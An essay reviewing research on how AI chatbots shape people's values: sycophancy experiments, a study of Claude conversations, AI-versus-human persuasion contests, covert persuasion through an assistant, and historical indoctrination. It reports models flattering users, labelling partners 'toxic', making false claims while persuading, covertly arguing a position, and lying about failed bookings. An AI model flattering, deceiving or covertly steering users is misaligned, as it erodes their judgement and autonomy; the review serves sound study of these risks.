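*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on how 11 models responded to requests for everyday advice. The models included GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Human advisers had endorsed what the asker did or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

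The researchers also asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people only imagined a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points on being right and 1.0 to 1.3 on repair. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that, on one exploratory measure, the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

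The preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), offers a possible reason: the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's view of the quarrel. Participants nonetheless rated these replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more.

None of this shows that anyone's values changed. A woman may care about fairness as much as ever and wrongly believe that she has been fair. But she can't correct a fault that she no longer sees, and the habit may spread. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The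 sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. If that effect lasts, people will spend less time with the friends who might have told them they were wrong.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, some of them moral. AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, which most experts had not predicted. The AI used flattering language and offered more considerations on the user's side, but its advice usually contained enough information to outweigh the flattery. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the shift away from people's initial leanings.

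These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one rather than with no chatbot. Flattering advice can be worse than candid advice but still better than none. The subject matter may also make a difference, because in a personal quarrel the AI gets only one side's account and has less basis for challenging it. Schwardmann's result is a good reason to doubt that sycophantic chatbots generally entrench people's views. It isn't evidence that people's moral judgement improved, since moving away from a first leaning can also be a mistake.

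None of these studies used a chatbot with its own moral view to promote, unlike persuasion experiments such as *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026).

### How often ordinary conversations put values at risk

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of everyday use, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead author works at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Other AI models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality, her value judgements or her actions. For value judgements, the scale ran from "none", where the chatbot helps a user clarify her own values, to "severe", where she systematically lets it make moral judgements for her.

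Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgements. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, 10,000 to 100,000 of them would have this potential. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

In the worst conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked the chatbot whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Nearly all these users had asked for its judgment, and they rarely disputed it.

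People have always taken moral questions to priests and friends, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else's verdict can be harmless. They therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, but they found no case of a distorted value judgement.

That count of zero is only weakly reassuring, because the method detects a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed, like the woman with the gambling app on day five, would probably see nothing to regret and so would not complain.

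Users' ratings are no better at revealing the problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually gone wrong received one far less often, probably because those signs included regret. A developer who trains on immediate approval will therefore miss regret that comes later or that the user never reports.

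In the same set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the potential for distortion rose over the year but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not say why it rose. The models may have changed, users may have grown more willing to confide in them, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. Schwardmann found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time, which is weak evidence against the models being the cause. The classifiers were also imprecise. Over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

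### What countermeasures have achieved

Most tests of countermeasures have measured a chatbot's replies, not its users' values. Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it. The examples did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but it backfired in the booking task, where the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

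Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used another model to write 3,600 conversations that invited a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to draw harmful replies. They then sampled 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of harmful ones. This training target therefore did little to reduce the problem, though raw user ratings might have made it worse.

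Telling a chatbot not to simply agree may reduce the harm from sycophancy more than labelling its replies as AI-written or changing their tone. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which this instruction cut the replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies had much the same effect whether participants believed a person or an AI had written them, and whether the style was warm or machine-like.

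Developers may hesitate to use even a cheap remedy if customers dislike it. Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with an agreeable chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model on default settings. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed answers. The default model had nearly the same effects as the agreeable one. However, Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice, so the commercial pressure may be weaker than this experiment suggests, at least outside personal quarrels.

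Reducing sycophancy can also create a different problem. A chatbot that tells a user plainly that she behaved badly in a quarrel is less sycophantic by Cheng's measure. But if she keeps returning for such verdicts and stops forming her own, Sharma's classifiers would flag that as a risk to her values. Asking her how the quarrel looks to the other person would avoid both problems, because it raises the objection she is missing and leaves the judgement to her.

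## How far a single conversation can move people

The chatbots in the sycophancy studies influenced people mostly by agreeing with them. In other experiments, researchers told AI models to argue for a chosen position and measured how far people's opinions moved. These experiments are the best guide to how well someone could use AI to change minds on purpose. Most of them concern opinions about policy, which can change while the values behind them stay the same.

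### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or as a sport. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either an AI or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference, in percentage points (pp), between its participants' later ratings and the control group's.

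| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
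| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but they were only 1.0 percentage points more persuasive than before, which could be due to chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 percentage points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various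 human groups.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then made the AI write replies of about that length at about that speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, give or take 1.7.

So the AI beat experts by writing more, and nothing here suggests that it had discovered the kind of hidden weakness in human judgement that Dai feared. The contest also suited it in some ways. Everyone typed, the partners were strangers, and the software stopped people from pasting in prepared text or writing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser on a doorstep, or a friend, might do better.

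### Why quantity persuades

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by a similar amount. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the partner understood them fell only about half as much. Slowing the AI also changed the length and pace of its messages, so the experiment can't fully separate those effects from the effect of making fewer claims. Long, rapid messages may persuade people by leaving them less time to think of objections.

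An earlier and larger study pointed the same way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an argument to fit the listener's moral outlook, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than 1 point. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that an AI could find and exploit their individual weaknesses, although the models had only a few facts about each participant, not months of private conversation.

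The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

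False claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) compares the method to the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic of piling up claims faster than an opponent can rebut them.

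Piling up claims might work for at least three reasons, which the 2026 experiments could not separate. Each claim might add a little to the case, which is ordinary learning if the claims are true. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds compelling. This resembles the search described earlier, in which an AI needs only one bad argument in a thousand to persuade someone. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would mean they have stopped assessing the claims themselves.

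Participants' ratings suggest that they didn't assess the persuaders' claims very well. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the participant thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants who heard false claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard true ones.

The 2025 study also included a small version of that search. The researchers trained a program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the program picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 pp to the effect of two openly available models, but made them slightly less accurate. One of them, small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024. For the leading commercial models the method added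 only about 0.6 pp, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another. Twelve drafts is a very small search, so little can be inferred from this result about what a search through thousands would find. But it shows that someone with a laptop-sized model and a record of past successes can train for persuasion directly, as Dai expected attackers to do.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to do something that takes more effort than moving a slider on a screen. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to get participants to sign a real petition without revealing that this was its aim. The petitions covered topics from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name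 and email address on the petition's own form and agree to receive updates.

A conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, the conversation also made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the group behind the petition when they could switch it to another charity.

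The settings that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither differs reliably from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support, but it raised signatures by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points.

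These experiments could have missed a modest correlation, because they had only eight or fifteen data points and every strategy raised signing by a broadly similar amount. A further analysis helps explain the result by showing that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. If a woman who already hates factory farming signs a petition about pigs after a seven-minute chat, the AI has got her to act on a value she already held.

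That is a separate kind of influence, and an experiment that only measures opinions would miss it. Someone who mobilises the people who hold one value, but not those who hold another, can change what a society does without changing what anyone in it cares about.

The fourth experiment comparing the AI with human persuaders measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking to a canvasser or the AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. (An earlier version of the paper put the lead at 10.8 pence, the figure Clark quotes in *Import AI 462*.) The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about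 what a single donation achieves, so its facts were about the act of giving and not only the cause. The margin is impressive because the canvassers were professionals who knew the charity well, but participants were giving away part of an unexpected bonus and did not have to commit to anything.

### Experiments on moral judgement

A few experiments come closer to testing whether values change. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o, one to reason from moral rules and the other from consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers estimated separately how much a person's answers depended on rules and how much on outcomes, since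 someone may care a great deal about both.

Each group moved towards the principle its AI had argued from, without giving up the other principle. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to outcomes. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread.) Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The difference in attachment to rules had shrunk by about two fifths, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. In a second experiment, similar shifts carried over into people's views on contested public policies.

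The study's main weakness is that the researchers tested people on the same dilemmas they had already discussed with the AI. Some may have remembered a verdict on a runaway vehicle without adopting the principle behind it. Still, the groups began with nearly identical moral leanings, discussed the same cases, and were randomly assigned to an AI. Their leanings differed afterward because the researchers had given the two AIs different instructions.

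*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes a smaller study of 53 young people in Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, they rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. High ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7.

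Some of the measured shift could have occurred without persuasion, because people who answer a question twice tend to give less extreme answers the second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The comparison cases don't rule this out, since they averaged about 5.5, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. The researchers report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but only 26 people contributed to the larger of the two effects. They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because people found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is indirect evidence at best, since people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them.

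It is also unclear how much of this concerns values, since people may judge a case differently only because they believe something new about it. Lyu's results are harder to explain this way, because people changed how they weighed rules against outcomes across many cases. These results are the best experimental evidence so far that a short series of conversations can shift something like a value, although no one has checked whether the shift lasts longer than two weeks.

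### How much lasts, and how much reaches people

Opinions about policy, which researchers have followed for longer, mostly return toward where they started. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Among participants who replied when the 2026 team contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found a similar pattern in education, where dialogue with an AI at first corrected misconceptions better than a textbook did, but its advantage was smaller two months later.

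If the effect of a conversation fades, that protects people who can wait before deciding, but not people who make an irreversible choice the next afternoon. Researchers also don't know whether a second or tenth conversation would renew the effect or add to it.

All these experiments have a more basic limit, which is that the researchers paid people for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who did not have to pay attention. They built an AI assistant with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the assistant began covertly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against whatever view the user held, but only when it could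 raise the subject naturally.

The eight-week covert campaign moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the single conversation about 21%.

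The assistant had few chances to persuade users. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40% of the targeted users never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the relevant passages were about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The targeted users were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

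This is the strongest evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift a nation's opinions by editing a chatbot's instructions. It supports Simon's view, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, that AI is unlikely to decide elections in the near future. It applies less well to other routes of influence, partly because the researchers deliberately kept their assistant restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. People rarely bring up basic income while planning lunch, but many bring chatbots their quarrels and moral doubts, as Sharma's study of everyday conversations showed, so an AI could try to influence those judgements without changing the subject. Persuaders also don't always need to hide, as with the recruit in the earlier example, who accepted a dinner invitation.

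### The case that people are hard to manipulate

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people worry far too much about being fooled. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that mass persuasion is very difficult and that people reject sound information more often than they accept bad information. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave an evolutionary explanation. Communication survives in a species only if it benefits both the sender and the receiver on average, so if listening had usually harmed our ancestors, natural selection would have made them stop. Chimpanzees come close to not listening, and generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans, by contrast, depend on what others tell them in almost everything they do. Mercier argues that they could become so open only because they also became good at checking claims and judging whom to trust, a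 combination he calls "open vigilance".

Research on election campaigns supports him. Velez and colleagues cite Kalla and Broockman, who found across 49 field experiments that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections, and Coppock and others, who found across 59 experiments that political advertisements had small effects whatever the message or audience. When Wiblin asked about AI, Mercier replied, "I don't think we should worry", though he added that he knew little about language models. He said this before any of the experiments described above had come out.

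The evolutionary argument is about averages, so it allows for harmful exceptions. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* recounts that Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who said he was a doctor in need of a taxi. A review of his book on the site Traditions of Conflict agrees that human gullibility has been exaggerated, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Another difficulty, which Wiblin raised, is that people now live among far more strangers and messages than their ancestors did. He compared this to diet, where instincts that once led people to good food now lead them to crisps. Mercier accepted the comparison but thought it showed how well people cope, since even most overweight people eat only slightly more calories than they should.

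The evolutionary argument has another gap when it comes to the long-run future. Natural selection can sharpen people's judgement only about mistakes that affect their survival or reproduction. Trusting a liar about which berries are safe can kill someone, but a mistaken view of what distant galaxies are for won't shorten anyone's life or leave them with fewer children. Whatever protects people from the first mistake may offer little protection from the second. *Risks from AI persuasion* also limits the argument to short exchanges with people one has no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and years of companionship with an AI might be more like those relationships than like a chat with a stranger.

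The new experiments are only a partial answer to Mercier. A shift of 13 points after a quarter of an hour is large by the standards of campaign research, but he never claimed that arguments don't work. In the same interview he described laboratory studies in which people readily gave up a confident wrong answer once someone showed them a good argument, and he blamed much modern stubbornness on media that people can't argue back to. People can argue back in a conversation, and in the 2025 study, talking with an AI was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Campaigns may have been weak partly because none could afford a patient, well-informed conversation with every voter. AI makes such conversations cheap, though people still have to want them.

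The finding about false claims is more damaging to Mercier's view. If vigilance works by checking what people hear, participants should have grown suspicious of partners who told them more falsehoods, but they hardly did. Mercier could reply that checking takes effort and that participants had nothing to lose by being wrong about housing policy. He distinguishes beliefs people act on from beliefs they only profess, and says someone with real evidence of a murderous conspiracy would be too frightened to talk about it. Small donations and signatures don't fully settle which kind of belief changed, since people also have little to lose by giving them.

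People probably resist persuasion more when they have firm views. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, notes that AI had less effect in the polarised United States and in discussions of well-known candidates. It judged AI to be a very good persuader but probably not a superhuman one, though the contest with the debaters has since overturned that judgement for typed conversation. If deep values are like loyalty to a party, a single conversation will seldom change them. But many questions about the long-run future, such as what people owe to digital minds, are more like basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because few voters had settled opinions about it.

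### When persuasion is no corruption

A change of mind is not evidence of manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which is open influence through reason, evidence and sound argument. Much of what the AI models did fits that description. Fact-checking rated 81% of their claims in the 2025 study accurate, and in the 2026 contest some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. If a woman changes her mind about a housing policy because she learned three true things about it, her deliberation has gone well. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees it as good news that AI persuades best with facts, though he expects people to compete to distort those facts.

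Jones and Bergen concede that the selective use of facts is harder to classify. A barrister can mislead a jury using only true statements if she leaves out the ones that hurt her client. Like the barrister, the AI in most of these experiments argued for a side it had been given, so its success is little evidence of which side was right.

One-sided argument can leave people better informed if it supplies the side they hadn't heard. In the open conversations about basic income, the AI always argued against the participant's existing view. It moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations towards opposition and opponents 0.22 towards support, and both groups may have understood the policy better afterwards. Lyu's experiment, by contrast, randomly assigned each participant an advocate for one moral theory and no advocate for the other, and the two groups' views diverged. A student whose only ethics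 teacher is a committed utilitarian is in a similar position, though she will probably meet other teachers.

An AI can also influence how people think without pushing them towards any conclusion. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which reflective conversations with an AI made them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect had not shrunk two weeks later. People who recognise that they could be mistaken should find it easier to consider opposing views, but they may also be easier to talk out of correct beliefs.

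## Years of exposure: schooling, propaganda and AI companions

Opinions that shift after a single conversation with an AI mostly drift back within months. Childhood, many marriages and many political regimes influence people for years, so their effects may go deeper. Because researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up under a dictatorship, they rely on natural experiments, in which a border, a birth date or an official timetable exposed some people to years of one-sided influence but not others much like them.

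### What schools can instil

The Nazis tried harder than most governments to shape the young. Racial ideology ran through the whole school curriculum and filled 45 of the 105 pages in the instruction handbook for the Hitler Youth, which young Germans had to join. To see how much of this indoctrination lasted, Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked some 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities seven questions about Jews. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, share the blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

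About 4% of all respondents met this standard, but about 10% of those born in the 1930s did, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. The three questions concern beliefs, but the other four are closer to values, since they include whether Jews should have equal rights and how the respondent would feel about a Jew marrying into the family. Averaged across all seven questions, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else, whose average was 3.15.

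Birth dates alone can't prove that indoctrination caused this, because the same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation. The youngest were six when the war ended and had hardly started school. Voigtländer and Voth answer that children show prejudice against outsiders before school age, and that memoirs describe indoctrination at five and six. People born in the 1920s, who had more years of Nazi schooling, were also more hostile to Jews on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical men had died in the war, and found that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

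Comparing regions provides better evidence. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme stood for the German parliament and won over 40% of the vote in some districts. Growing up under the Nazis raised antisemitism much more in places where these parties had done well. Children elsewhere in Germany also lived through the war and the defeat, so those experiences don't easily explain the difference.

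The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head did not predict where the effect was larger, so Voigtländer and Voth attribute most of the effect to schools and youth organisations. They infer this by elimination, because these reached children everywhere and there was no unexposed group for comparison.

China later provided such a comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, its government introduced a new high-school politics textbook, one group of provinces at a time, as part of a reform meant to give students "a correct worldview". Students who started high school a year apart in the same province could therefore study different textbooks for all three years. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They compared the change in attitudes between successive year groups in provinces that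 had just switched with the change between the same year groups elsewhere. This rules out the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of anything that affected all students of a given age.

Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic but were warier of unrestrained democracy and of free markets. Most shifts were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, though trust in local officials rose by about 0.25. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who hold a view because of a message, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%, and more than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20%. Earlier research estimated a rate of roughly 3–8% for the American channel Fox News.

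These students were among the best informed in the country. They knew that the Communist Party influenced their textbooks, they could find other views online, and they attended Peking University, which has a reputation for attracting critics of the government. The book affected them anyway, and the effect was still present several years after they first opened it. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, so the book had not simply made them more trusting.

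Some of the change may have been ordinary learning. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one knew more about which Chinese officials face elections. Learning about elections they hadn't known existed would give students a reason to think China is more democratic. But the government chose which facts to include, as a barrister does when persuading a jury without saying anything false. The students' wariness about democracy is harder to explain by new facts and looks more like a change in values.

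### Where indoctrination failed

The same reform missed some of its targets. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but if anything the new textbook made them care slightly less. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a cost to economic growth, which the government was also promoting, and that the book gave the subject little space. Attempts to strengthen a national identity shared by all ethnic groups had no clear effect. Students' political activity didn't change detectably either, though undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to be politically active. Students did invest less in stocks and bonds, in line with their new doubts about markets.

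Pressure can also provoke resistance. Cantoni and colleagues cite Fouka's research on the early twentieth-century United States, where policies meant to assimilate German-Americans backfired.

Nazi indoctrination was also much less effective in places where few people had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. They also quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who thought that children like him "never had a chance" unless their parents dared to pass on their opposition. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a town with few antisemitic voters also had more parents and neighbours who might contradict the teacher. If confirmation bias is the reason, a message that matches no old prejudice should mostly fail. But if children are protected by contradiction at home,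 such a message could succeed wherever adults have no view to pass on, which may be the case for many questions about the distant future.

East Germany's government controlled schools, newspapers and television for four decades but could not keep its citizens' loyalty. In a survey about thirty years later, 22% of the former East Germans who answered said they had taken part in the protests and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 and had not belonged to the ruling party or worked in a sensitive public job, though some may have exaggerated their part. Yet even these opponents kept one of the regime's central attitudes, as they wanted the state to do more for its citizens than West Germans did.

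### How long the effects last

After the Second World War, the Allies split Germany along a line unrelated to what Germans on either side wanted from government. Incomes in the two parts had been almost identical before the war. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used this division to study how communism affects what people want from the state. They drew on a large household survey that asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care.

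In 1997, seven years after reunification, people from East Germany were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable people from West Germany to say that this was only or mostly the state's job. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute about a quarter of the gap to the East's relative poverty, which made its people the main beneficiaries of state spending. The rest could reflect habit, communist teaching or the belief, more common in the East, that social conditions determine how people's lives turn out.

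Migration is the main weakness of the comparison. Around three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most likely to go. But if the gap only reflected who had left, it should not have shrunk after reunification, yet at first it shrank quickly. Between 1997 and 2002 it fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of this came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones entering the survey. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept shrinking at that pace.

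*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added answers from 2017 and found that East Germans still favoured a larger role for the state. Among people who answered in all three years, the gap had not narrowed significantly since 2002. At the pace of those fifteen years, East and West would agree about support for the unemployed by 2025, about support for the sick by 2115 and about care by 2225. These dates should not be taken literally, since they extend very small changes over a century or more, but they show that the rapid early change was a poor guide to what came later.

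The attitude also reached people who had never lived under communism. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln studied nearly 900 Germans born in the 1990s. Those with a parent from the East were more likely to favour state support for families and for the old, while being born in the East made no clear difference by itself. The sample is small, and the effect of having an Eastern parent was too uncertain to distinguish from zero on the other three questions. Voigtländer and Voth found something similar for antisemitism. In towns where the generation born in the 1930s contained the most extremists, people born after 1975 were also more antisemitic than the town's earlier voting record would predict.

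Long exposure can evidently shape adults as well as children, at least when it includes daily experience of how a system works and not just lessons about it. The antisemitism surveys fit the view that indoctrination works mainly on the young, but in the East German surveys the gap between East and West was wider among older people. It was 21 to 49 points, depending on the question, among Germans born in 1930 or earlier, compared with 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975. The East Germans in the older group were already in their late teens or older when the state was founded, and then lived in it for forty years.

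Persistence does not show that anyone's values were corrupted. An East German may have concluded from experience that state pensions were one of the few things her government did well, and she could be right. West Germans' preferences also developed under a particular regime, and moved towards a larger role for the state between 1997 and 2017. The surveys can show that two upbringings produced different values, but not which values would have survived sound deliberation. The antisemitic indoctrination is a much clearer case of corruption, because it depended on falsehoods about Jews and on keeping children from hearing anything else.

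### When people can look elsewhere

Access to other sources seems the obvious remedy for one-sided exposure. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested it with university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship, and left the others with the ordinary censored internet. For four months, they also offered some of the students who had the tool small incentives to visit blocked Western news sites.

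Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Price had not been much of an obstacle before, because such tools cost at most $25 a month and some were free.

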